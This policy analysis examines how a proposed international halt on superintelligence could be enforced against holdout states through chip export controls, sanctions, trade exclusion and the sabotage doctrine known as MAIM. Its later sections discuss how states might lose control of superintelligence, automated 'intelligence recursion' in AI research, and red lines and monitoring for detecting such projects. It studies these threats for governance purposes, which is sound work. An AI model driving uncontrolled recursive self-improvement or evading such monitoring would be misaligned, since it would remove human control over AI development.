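A holdout could avoid large sites by splitting a training run among many small ones. This is harder to do well because data moves slowly between distant sites, and the MIRI draft would ban research into better ways of doing it. Barnett suggests that if the methods improve anyway, internet providers could look for the traffic that such training produces, though he expects a competent state might be able to disguise it. A holdout's own internet providers would presumably not help with the search.

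Better algorithms make all of this worse. The 10^26 run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 370 in three years to finish on the same schedule. Members could probably find the 10,000-chip project by satellite, but they might discover the 370-chip one only if someone leaked it.

### American controls on China since 2022

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Its policy has since changed direction several times. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it, and the Commerce Department formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

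In January 2026 Washington also eased its rules on the H200, an Nvidia chip that computes about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. It approved sales to 10 Chinese companies. Beijing then restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. By November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia has since stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, but the ones in Hong Kong would fill 60 sites of 10,000 chips each. If Beijing decided to race, it could let them into the mainland, a short drive away.

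Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper proposing a way to track chips, cites an estimate that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. It also describes the October 2026 arrest of a Californian server dealer. Prosecutors allege that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. In such cases, investigators used shipping and payment records to trace the chips months or years later.

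That delay is a weakness of export controls in general. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls work only if officials can check who uses a chip after its sale and detect shipments through third countries. The rules themselves give officials no way to do either. In a halt, if investigators took six months to trace a shipment, someone could already have used the chips to train a prohibited model.

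Chinese companies also rented chips abroad, which was legal under American controls. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, puts China's access to foreign cloud computing in 2026 at the equivalent of 1 million H100s, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That is about 12 times the estimate for Horinger. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises reporting by The Information that Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing this way, and that it was vital for training Kimi K3, one of China's best models.

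On November 19, 2026, Washington moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to chips through data centres abroad. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to supply chips to any data centre that they know will provide significant computing to Chinese companies. They also generally need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, which the Commerce Department considers likely routes for diversion. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Moonshot has dropped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, according to Parekh.

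The rule is much looser than a halt would need. It defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, and one H100 counts for 15,840. A data centre could therefore provide Chinese customers with about 757 H100-equivalents before the rule applied. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, that many chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. This is acceptable for a rule designed to preserve an American lead, but would not be for the MIRI draft.

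### What China has built for itself

SMIC was producing 7-nanometre processors for Huawei phones within a year of the first controls. It used older lithography machines, and PauseAI reports that a large share of its output was defective. Cottier and Bye cite estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C AI chips by the end of March 2026. At about three-quarters of an H100 each, they equal roughly 690,000 H100s.

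Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly 4 percent as much total computing capacity as Nvidia. They think export controls restrict Huawei's most important means of expanding, and that the company is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

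But Horinger is enormous by the standards of a halt. Even in the slower 16-bit format, 81,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours and 10^26 in about a month. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the world's total.

Chinese developers have also learned to use Huawei's chips. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that the Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). This lets DeepSeek save its Nvidia chips for training, but it does not prove that Huawei can replace Nvidia at the frontier, because running a finished model is easier than training one. DeepSeek also reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia,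 according to Hart's *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (2026).

Some of the progress came from distilling American models, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation gives a developer some of the benefit of a large training run without paying for one. Parekh reports that OpenAI and Anthropic began policing the practice much more aggressively in September 2026. In October, DeepSeek researchers estimated that if the companies stopped it completely, the gap between the best American and Chinese models might grow to nine months, from three to six.

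Washington has also tried to control access to models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a US letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. A halt would make distillation less of a problem over time. A holdout could still copy what members' existing models can do, but those models would no longer be improving, so the holdout would have to make any further advances itself.

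### Slowing a rival is easier than stopping one

China has far less computing capacity than the United States, yet its best models trail by only months. One reading is that chip controls do not work, a view Muhammad Amir takes in his article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs. He argues that nuclear arms control is a good model for the rules of AI governance but a poor one for enforcement, because data, algorithms, computing and talent are spread across the world economy.

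He is right about algorithms and talent, but computing is much more concentrated than he suggests. The controls have also never been fairly tested as a complete embargo. While they were in force, Chinese companies smuggled chips, rented them, bought some under licence and learned from American models. The United States closed several of those routes only in the past few months, so nobody yet knows how far China would fall behind without those routes.

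Even a successful embargo might not be enough for a halt. American policy aims to keep a lead, so it succeeds if China stays nine months behind a moving frontier. In a halt the frontier stops moving, so a country nine months behind reaches it in nine months, or in two years if the embargo slows it down, and then moves past it. To stop a holdout for good, members would have to keep its computing power below whatever amount turns out to be dangerous, and that amount falls as algorithms improve.

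Cutting off chips is much more likely to work against a country with no chip industry and only a few hundred AI chips. With 300 H100s, such a country would need about 11 years for a 10^26 FLOP training run using today's algorithms, and it would have trouble making the algorithmic improvements that could shorten that time.

### How the target could retaliate

Unlike a small holdout, China could do a lot to retaliate against a chip embargo, because it refines most of the world's gallium and rare earths, which chipmakers, carmakers and arms manufacturers need. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, Beijing banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States. It suspended the ban for about a year in November 2025 during a trade truce. A coalition that imposed a total chip embargo should expect China to restrict mineral exports again, and other members might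 suffer more than the United States.

China could also withhold its own AI technology. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, and exporters must register in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Withholding technology would be weak retaliation against a halt, because members would have given up developing more capable AI and would be glad if China kept its methods from spreading.

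An embargo also encourages its target to become self-sufficient. Beijing is already turning away American chips that Chinese companies want, so that those companies buy from Chinese suppliers instead. This leaves China with less computing power in the short run, but would eventually give it a supply chain that nobody else could cut off. If building that supply chain takes more than a decade, members might accept the trade, but a halt could need to last several decades.

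Taiwan is the most dangerous pressure point, because China could threaten or blockade the island to force TSMC to supply it, or to stop TSMC supplying anyone else. China now has some interest in keeping TSMC's plants running, but a complete embargo would weaken that interest because China would no longer get anything from them. Members of a halt could manage without new AI chips better than countries in a race, but TSMC also makes processors for their phones and computers.

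### The case where China joins

Scher and colleagues' plan answers most of this by assuming that China is enforcing the embargo. They think that if the United States and China were both very worried about ASI, a coalition led by the two could bring in other developers or hold them back enough to make them safe.

If China joined, the remaining holdouts would lose access to the only chip industry outside the Western supply chain that makes AI chips at scale. They already have trouble buying from it. In September 2026, Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Smugglers would lose their biggest market, and Chinese customs officers and spies would be looking for them. China's minerals would become a way to put pressure on holdouts instead of a threat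 to members.

The remaining problem would be chips already in other countries. Many of the foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies are in Southeast Asia. If a host government refused to join and seized the hardware, it could have a large stock of chips without importing any. One percent of the foreign computing that China reportedly uses would equal 10,000 H100s, enough to pass the draft's limit in 28 hours. Barnett thinks members could manage a few uncooperative states through pressure or the threat of force, but that enough untracked hardware in such states could make the system unworkable. Members would have to inspect, buy or move those chips before the agreement took effect.

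## Can sanctions and trade exclusion bring a holdout in?

Chip denial is meant to make a holdout unable to build ASI, while most other economic measures are meant to make it unwilling to, by leaving it worse off outside the agreement. These other measures have a fair chance of working on governments that are unsure about ASI, or that hope to benefit from a halt without sharing its burdens. They will probably fail against a government that expects ASI to put it ahead of every rival, and even successful sanctions may take years to work.

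### What members would restrict and what they would offer

The MIRI draft does not specify how severe its sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans should be. MIRI would also ban imports of a holdout's AI services and limit the supply of raw materials and other inputs to the holdout's AI industry.

An import ban deprives a holdout's AI companies of foreign customers, while broader trade sanctions hurt its whole economy. Asset freezes only matter if the government or its companies keep money in members' banks. Visa bans do little harm to the members that impose them and put some pressure on a holdout's officials, but banning its AI researchers keeps them at home, where they can work on the holdout's AI project. A better model, mentioned by Scher and colleagues, is the United States' 1992 offer of up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with expertise in weapons and other high technology.

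Article VIII of the draft would also bar members from helping prohibited research elsewhere. They could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it, or supply tools for it. Scher and colleagues intend this to cover cases such as a company in one country hiring someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each member government would have to stop the part on its own territory. MIRI says the rules would also apply to members' citizens and companies abroad, so an American professor could not supervise a banned project at a university in a state that has not joined.

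Besides technical aid for poorer countries, the main reward for joining is permission to own and make AI chips under supervision, without fear of attack. Members could keep running existing AI models and develop specialised systems for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

These rewards are worth most when nobody outside the agreement has better AI. MIRI acknowledges that a non-Party might develop a more capable model than any available to members, whose own general-purpose models would have stopped improving. Companies in member countries would then want to buy the holdout's services, and their governments would find the import ban much harder to maintain.

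### When staying out still pays

The earlier comparison of a leader's possible gain (*G*) and loss (*L*) from racing, given a chance of catastrophe *p*, needs two more terms. Let *S* be the cost of the sanctions and *J* the benefit of joining, after subtracting the burden of inspections. The leader stays out and races while:

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* > *S* + *J*

Suppose two leaders value their country's survival at 30 years of its national income. One is doubtful about ASI and expects only a moderate gain. The other expects a decisive advantage and believes the 95-to-5 odds that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* attributes to a reckless leader. The numbers are invented, but they show how differently the same sanctions could affect the two leaders.

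| | Doubtful leader | Leader expecting dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe (*p*) | 10% | 5% |
| Gain from success (*G*), in years of national income | 3.5 | 30 |
| Loss from catastrophe (*L*), in years of national income | 30 | 30 |
| Expected value of racing, in years of national income | 0.15 | 27 |
| Time for sanctions costing 2% of income a year to outweigh it | 7.5 years | 1,350 years |
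| Time for sanctions costing 10% of income a year to outweigh it | 18 months | 270 years |

Sanctions could plausibly move the doubtful leader, especially if joining brought some benefits too. No realistic sanctions would move the other one.

Changing a leader's estimate of the danger could have far more effect than sanctions. If the doubtful leader raised their estimate of the risk from 10 percent to 11, racing would look like a bad bet even without sanctions. The leader who expects dominance would have to put the risk above 50 percent to reach the same conclusion.

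The table also assumes that both leaders expect to finish the project. If the second leader saw only a 1% chance of finishing before members intervened, the expected value of racing would fall from 27 years of income to about 0.27. Sanctions costing a tenth of national income would outweigh that in under three years. Sanctions are therefore much more useful against a determined holdout if chip denial has already made its leader think success is unlikely.

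A government with no plans to build ASI may stay out because inspections are a nuisance and the halt would protect it even if it didn't join, so a small penalty or reward could be enough to bring it in.

### How trade penalties can make a coalition grow

Environmental treaties face a similar problem, because each country would like the others to bear the cost. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that trade restrictions against outsiders can solve it. When few countries have joined, an outsider loses few customers. As more of its trading partners join, it loses more, and eventually the remaining countries join out of self-interest. Before membership reaches that point, the penalties are weak, and members may be tempted to leave.

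In the decision rule, *S* therefore rises with every new member. A halt led by the United States and China might start close to the tipping point, because so many countries depend on trade with one or both. MIRI thinks most countries with many advanced chips depend on this trade.

Outsiders must also believe that members will apply the penalties. An import ban on AI services is fairly believable, since members' own AI companies would benefit from it. A ban on selling to the holdout is less believable, because members' exporters would lose money and lobby for exceptions.

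William Nordhaus, another economist, tested the idea for climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015), using a model that divided the world into 15 regions. Club members set a minimum carbon price and charged a uniform tariff on all imports from nonmembers. Without a tariff, the only stable coalitions did very little about emissions. A small tariff produced a large coalition that cut emissions substantially. But the tariff had to rise with the demands on members, and a halt would require countries to give up what some of them see as the most valuable technology in the world. Unlike a climate club, which can succeed with a few countries outside it, a halt could also fail because of a single holdout.

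The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best real example of trade exclusion. Members had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members, and later also exports of the chemicals to them and imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Non-members that could show they followed the rules were exempt, and a similar exemption would be useful for Taiwan in a halt. Every UN member state has now joined the protocol.

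Trade limits were only part of the reason holdouts joined. Industry was already developing substitutes at a tolerable cost, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch. They set aside $160 million for the first three years and promised another $80 million if China and India joined, which both did. Countries in a halt could also offer money, but they would have no substitute for ASI to offer.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and, since 2000, has also banned trade between members and non-members in certain chemicals with both industrial and military uses. The prospect of this ban helped persuade the United States to join. Its chemical companies lobbied for ratification, warning that they could otherwise lose up to $600 million a year in exports.

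The Chemical Weapons Convention now has 193 members. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed it, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Egypt, Israel and North Korea all have long-running conflicts with their neighbours, and a limit on the chemical trade matters little to a government that thinks its security is at stake. Syria was in a similar position until 2013, when it joined under the threat of American air strikes. Trade penalties brought in countries that wanted to buy and sell chemicals, but had much less effect on governments that wanted the weapons or a bargaining chip. Holdouts from an AI halt could divide in the same way.

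### How often sanctions work

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, third edition, 2007), the standard source of evidence on sanctions, analyses 174 cases. Each case gets a score from 1 to 4 for how far the target did what the sanctioning states wanted, and another for how much the sanctions contributed. A case counts as a success if the two scores multiply to 9 or more. By that standard, about a third of sanctions succeeded. The rate was about half for modest aims, such as freeing a political prisoner, and about 30 percent for major changes in policy. Giving up ASI would be a major change for any government that wanted it.

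The rate was also 34 percent in the 1990 edition, with 40 successes in 115 cases. The National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) reports that both sides of the debate cite this figure. Optimists find it higher than expected, while sceptics doubt that it is accurate or that one in three is impressive.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five, about 4 percent of all the cases. He concluded that direct or indirect force had settled 18 of the other 35. In eight he found no evidence that the target had made the demanded concession, six were not economic sanctions by his definition, and three were indeterminate.

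Pape thinks most modern states can resist economic pressure. Nationalism makes people willing to suffer rather than give in to foreigners. Governments find substitutes for the goods they lose, and unpopular rulers can shift the economic harm onto their opponents.

Pape's figure is too pessimistic as a forecast for a halt. He measured what sanctions achieve by themselves and deliberately left aside whether they make force more effective. The MIRI draft would combine sanctions with a threat of force, so some of the 18 cases he removed may be relevant. He also separates sanctions, which are meant to change a government's mind, from embargoes that deny a rival particular goods, so his results have little bearing on chip denial.

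The higher estimate also has problems. Governments sometimes give in to a threat before anyone imposes sanctions, and studies of imposed sanctions miss those successes. Other sanctions were never likely to work. An essay in Cato Unbound gives the example of the symbolic measures Ronald Reagan imposed after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. In many such cases, informed officials did not much expect to change the target's policies. Serious sanctions with wide support may therefore do better than the average.

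Success also depends on the type of sanction. The American think tank CNAS (2019) puts the success rate at about 40 percent for conventional trade and financial sanctions, but only about 20 percent for most targeted ones, such as measures against a single industry. A ban on a holdout's AI services would be a targeted sanction, so members might have to restrict ordinary trade to put much pressure on the holdout.

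Sanctions might work too slowly to stop a holdout's training run. In December 1990, Hufbauer and Schott told Congress that sanctions would probably force Iraq out of Kuwait, but that, judging from past cases, this would take one to two years. A holdout with 10,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under four months. Members of a halt agreement would therefore have to impose sanctions when a country refused to join or began collecting chips, rather than wait until it started training.

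### North Korea and Iran

North Korea is a discouraging case, although MIRI cites it and Iran as good examples of how the world can deal with states that pursue dangerous technology. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions days after the test, but waited until 2016 and 2017 to ban most of the country's main exports, including coal, textiles and seafood. North Korea's exports fell by more than 80 percent in 2018, but it kept its weapons.

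The harshest sanctions on North Korea came a decade after its first nuclear test. A similar delay would make sanctions useless against ASI, which members need to stop before anyone builds it. Sanctions can also depend heavily on one large trading partner. China accounts for most of North Korea's trade and has been reluctant to push its neighbour towards collapse, though it might enforce sanctions more strictly if it feared ASI.

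Sanctions can also make the forbidden technology more attractive. North Korea's leaders see nuclear weapons as protection against foreign pressure, so more pressure gives them another reason to keep the weapons. In the decision rule, *G* rises along with *S*. A government that hoped ASI would free it from sanctions might respond to them by trying to build ASI faster.

Iran is a more encouraging case. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on its nuclear programme in December 2006. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, major Iranian banks lost access to the SWIFT payment network, and Iran's oil exports fell by about half. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100 and to give up most of its enriched uranium. In return, it got relief from most nuclear sanctions and kept a limited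 programme under inspection. American officials estimated that the cuts lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb from two or three months to at least a year.

The MIRI draft includes a similar offer to holdouts, which could keep AI chips if they accepted supervision. A government can present that to its people as a compromise, which is easier than surrendering everything. But negotiators reached the deal with Iran almost nine years after the first UN sanctions, and by then Iran had gone from a few hundred centrifuges to thousands. The United States left the deal in 2018, and UN sanctions returned in 2025.

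The deal also depended on a year's warning, which gave other countries time to react if Iran cheated. A holdout that kept 10,000 H100s and expelled the inspectors could break the draft's training limit in little more than a day. A deal that left it with so many chips would need a way to disable them quickly. Article VII of the draft allows for remote shut-off mechanisms, but Scher and colleagues think secure versions may take years to develop.

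### Controls on money and researchers

Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* reproduces questions that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, put to supporters of a halt in March 2026. Ball asked whether, if only the United States and China agreed to stop, the two countries would need capital controls to keep American investors from funding chip factories, data centres and laboratories elsewhere. He also asked whether the United States would have to revoke the passports of AI researchers and chip engineers. He pointed out that such controls are common in autocratic regimes, and asked whether the agreement should instead include every country that could host large data centres.

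MIRI had published a partial answer four months earlier, in its post on non-Parties. It wants nearly every country to join eventually, so the controls would matter most in the early years. Until they do, it relies on the ban on assisting prohibited research and on incentives and penalties for individual researchers.

Ball has found a gap in the funding rules. Article VIII bans only the funding of research, which does not include building a data centre or a chip factory that uses existing methods. An American fund could apparently invest in either one in a non-Party state unless members imposed separate sanctions.

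Members could close this gap without stopping people from moving their savings abroad. *Outbound Investment Controls* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023) discusses American plans to screen investment in China's AI, quantum computing and semiconductor industries. The final rules took effect in January 2025 and bar Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI models using more than 10^25 FLOP. A halt would need a lower threshold and would have to cover every non-Party. Investors could try to route money through companies in other countries, so banks would have to check who ultimately received it.

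Researchers are harder to control than investments. Besides the threat of arrest, MIRI would discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to rogue states. Under Article IX, inspectors could track the employment of people who had worked on restricted topics. MIRI would also fund safer research jobs for former AI developers, so a holdout would have to pay more to recruit them. These measures do not require the United States to revoke passports.

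Both the incentives and the restrictions have precedents. From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents, wherever they live, have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Paying all 5,000 an average of $1 million a year would cost $5 billion, which the founding members could easily afford. But a researcher determined to build ASI would not stay for the money, and the threat of arrest means little to someone who never leaves the holdout's territory. If a few hundred people matter that much, governments will be tempted to stop them from leaving. *The Wall Street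 Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities were already telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

The bans on teaching and publishing may be the hardest to defend in a democracy. The United States has treated some nuclear information as secret since 1946, even when private citizens produce it. Scher and colleagues note that no court has settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive*. They accept that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think the present course is riskier because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of ASI. That argument will not persuade anyone who thinks ASI is far off.

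### Retaliation and the cost to members

Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them. In an analysis of American chip controls, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that overly strict rules would cut US technology companies off from major foreign markets, worsen the trade balance and probably slow AI development, though supporters of a halt would count that slowdown as a benefit. A holdout's neighbours and main suppliers would lose far more trade than distant members, so they would have the most reason to look for exceptions. The MIRI draft has no fund to compensate them.

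A holdout that is a major supplier could retaliate effectively against sanctions, though a small one could do little. During the 2025 trade war, China required export licences for seven rare earths, which are used in products such as magnets and electronics. The podcast episode *Live from Hong Kong* (2025) describes how the rule applied to companies worldwide, with what amounted to an unofficial ban on licences for American ones. Lifting that ban was a critical part of the truce the two governments reached in Geneva. The pressure worked quickly because American manufacturers had no ready substitute. A holdout that controlled a similar material could try to split the coalition by selling only to members that ignored the sanctions.

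A large country can endure sanctions, as Russia has. Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank reserves in 2022. According to speakers at a Hoover Institution event, Russia stabilised its markets within weeks by raising interest rates and imposing capital controls. Its financial system did not collapse, partly because China and other countries kept cooperating with it. A country in Russia's position would lose its most important alternative partner if China joined the coalition, but if China were the holdout, members would be trying to isolate a much larger economy.

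Sanctions also tend to weaken as companies find ways around them. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that AI is still a favourable case, because no dense network of subsidiaries, joint ventures and export routes has formed around model training. That is too optimistic about computing hardware, since Chinese companies already rent large numbers of chips abroad and smugglers have brought others into China. The essay is more convincing when it argues that a rule will be easier to enforce if members agree on it before businesses have built their plans around avoiding it than if they wait five years.

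## Can sabotage stop a holdout without starting a war?

Sanctions leave a holdout's computers running, so if they fail or would take too long, members could attack the project by corrupting its software, damaging its hardware or cutting its power. Sabotage could probably delay most AI projects, and might end a small one whose owner can't replace lost chips. It is unlikely to stop a major power permanently, and a campaign damaging enough to attempt this would carry a serious risk of war.

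### Two uses of sabotage

The MIRI draft would use sabotage to enforce a ban, with cyber operations among the last-resort measures in Article XII.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, proposed sabotage for a world with no ban. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Rival states would threaten to sabotage any bid to dominate the world through AI, and fear of sabotage would deter them all from trying.

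Most of the published debate is about MAIM. Much of it also applies to a halt, with some important differences.

| | Enforcing a ban (MIRI draft) | Deterring rivals (MAIM) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers sabotage | Credible evidence of work towards ASI, which members presume if training exceeds the limit without authorisation | A project that rivals think could give one state dominance or escape control |
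| What the saboteur is doing | It has stopped developing more capable AI | It may be developing more capable AI too |
| How the target can rebuild | With whatever it can make or smuggle | With its own chips and normal suppliers |
| How others react | Members agree not to retaliate | The target and its allies may retaliate |

### The argument for MAIM

The case for MAIM has five steps:

1. A state that alone possesses ASI threatens every other state's survival. It could use ASI to dominate them, or lose control of it and endanger everyone.
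2. Rivals can detect such a project before it succeeds.
3. They can disable it in time.
4. They would rather accept the risks of sabotage than let the project finish.
5. Every government knows this, so none attempts it.

Rivals would begin with espionage and covert interference with training. If that failed, they could move on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres and power plants, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the target several chances to back down.

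Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want governments to make this arrangement more stable. Rivals would discuss which projects they could not tolerate and allow some inspection of their data centres. They would build the data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid fortifying them in ways that looked like preparation for a rush to build ASI.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate after an attack, but the mechanism is different. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAIM works by stopping a project before it succeeds, so it doesn't need a guaranteed counterattack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows what is lost without one. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a state gains from striking first only if the prize is worth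 more than:

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the rival's arsenal, *D* is the damage the attacker suffers if it doesn't, and *I* is the upfront cost. Suppose *D* is 100 and *I* is 1. With an even chance of success, the prize must exceed 102. If the rival protects its weapons so well that the chance falls to 5 percent, the prize must exceed 1,920, and striking first makes no sense. But the model assumes that whoever first builds and controls human-level AI will dominate the loser completely, so the loser cannot retaliate afterwards and any deterrence has to come from the chance that the project will fail.

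It therefore matters whether sabotage ends a project or only delays it. In the earlier sanctions example, the leader who expected dominance valued racing at 27 years of national income. If sabotage had a 90 percent chance of ending the project for good, that value would fall to 2.7 years. If it delayed the project by a year, and nobody else could overtake the leader in the meantime, the leader would still expect nearly all of the 27 years.

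### Would governments feel threatened enough?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that ASI would necessarily bring world domination. If AI improves gradually, the leading country may not get far ahead, and one that falls behind could steal the leader's model. Nuclear-armed states could also protect enough of their weapons to deter an attack. Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND is also sceptical. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he writes that superintelligence will probably arrive in some fields long before others, and that its discoveries will take years to turn into products and military power.

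Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of a few months could become decisive once there is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without humans and each generation designs the next. They also assume that security analysts in Washington and Beijing understand the danger, but Mazarr sees little sign of that in either government's behaviour. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers are likely to dismiss ASI as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. That makes a preventive war less likely, but it also means governments may underestimate the risk of losing control.

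A halt would strengthen the motive for sabotage. American and Chinese models are only months apart today, so neither government has an obvious reason to think the other is about to get too far ahead to catch. Under a halt, members would have stopped development while a holdout continued, and they would have joined because they thought ASI was dangerous. So the first step of the MAIM argument is more convincing for a halt than for the race that MAIM was designed for.

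### Can rivals see a bid for ASI in time?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals would watch chips and data centres, which they can see, but could miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although their intelligence agencies had followed Chinese AI for years. Work on ASI may also be spread over many laboratories and sites.

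Arnold worries about both false alarms and missed threats. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for an attempt to build ASI quickly, and attack. Or it might miss a real breakthrough and do nothing. Spying could make matters worse, because an agent sent to check on a rival's progress could also steal its methods, and the rival would have trouble telling which the agent was there to do.

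A threat also needs a red line, which is a specified activity that will trigger a stated response. *Refining MAIM* (David Abecassis, MIRI, 2025) sets three conditions for a good red line: nobody can reach the forbidden result without crossing it, others can monitor it, and governments can explain it clearly. The essay finds MAIM weakest on these points.

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis considers that dangerously late, because such systems might reach ASI before anyone could respond. The moment a developer crossed the line would also be hard to identify, since a company can automate a little more of its research every month without any single step seeming worth a conflict. This gradual automation has arguably begun. Rendall and colleagues point to the crucial role AI coding agents already play in building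 AI, and no government has publicly treated that as grounds for sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce ASI, which leaves time to act. They also argue that vague threats can deter. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has wanted to test exactly how destructive the attack would have to be.

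The second reply doesn't carry over well to AI research. The threshold for an American nuclear response is vague, but everyone would notice a national blackout. People outside a laboratory might not notice for months if AI systems took over its last few tasks. The first reply depends on how fast a recursion would go, which nobody can know in advance.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at producing advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. Rivals could monitor that more easily, but they would also have to give up developing advanced AI. The MIRI draft follows this approach with its training limit and chip rules, so inspectors don't have to judge how close a model is to ASI. Small sites and better algorithms would still be a problem, as they are for an embargo.

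MAIM also has a circularity problem. Its supporters hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. But Abecassis points out that a state cannot enforce a red line it cannot monitor, and it may not be able to monitor one without inspections. A treaty solves this for members, who agree to inspections when they join, but not for holdouts.

### Would the threat make rivals hide or hurry?

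Suppose China suspects that the United States is close to ASI. China can wait for better intelligence and risk being dominated, or attack and risk a war over a mistake. The United States knows this, and might strike first to protect its project. Arnold calls this situation deeply unstable. Mazarr adds that a state which reached ASI quickly enough could prevent the sabotage, so the threat of sabotage also gives states a reason to move faster.

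Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to ASI, with or without MAIM. Russia, for example, has a weak AI industry and might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. They think agreed warnings and inspections would make such a crisis less likely. They also think hiding would put a rival at a serious disadvantage, because fortifying an AI project takes time and money away from research and would reveal the rival's intentions.

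They are right that the fear would exist anyway, but a country can want protection without having aggressive intentions. Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and defend parts of its AI industry so that nobody could disable it in a surprise attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry, to deter conflict. If Washington took this advice, supporters of MAIM in Beijing could see the precautions as a bid for dominance.

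Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each invests enough to avoid falling far behind. This might lower the risk of war, but it would not stop either country from building ASI. A supporter of a halt could accept this plan only if ASI turned out to be safe or very slow to arrive.

An agreement could ban some ways of hiding data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests prohibiting them in bunkers or on submarines. The rule wouldn't bind a holdout, but members that accepted it could treat a new underground data centre as a clear warning and a reason to act before any training began.

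### What Stuxnet achieved

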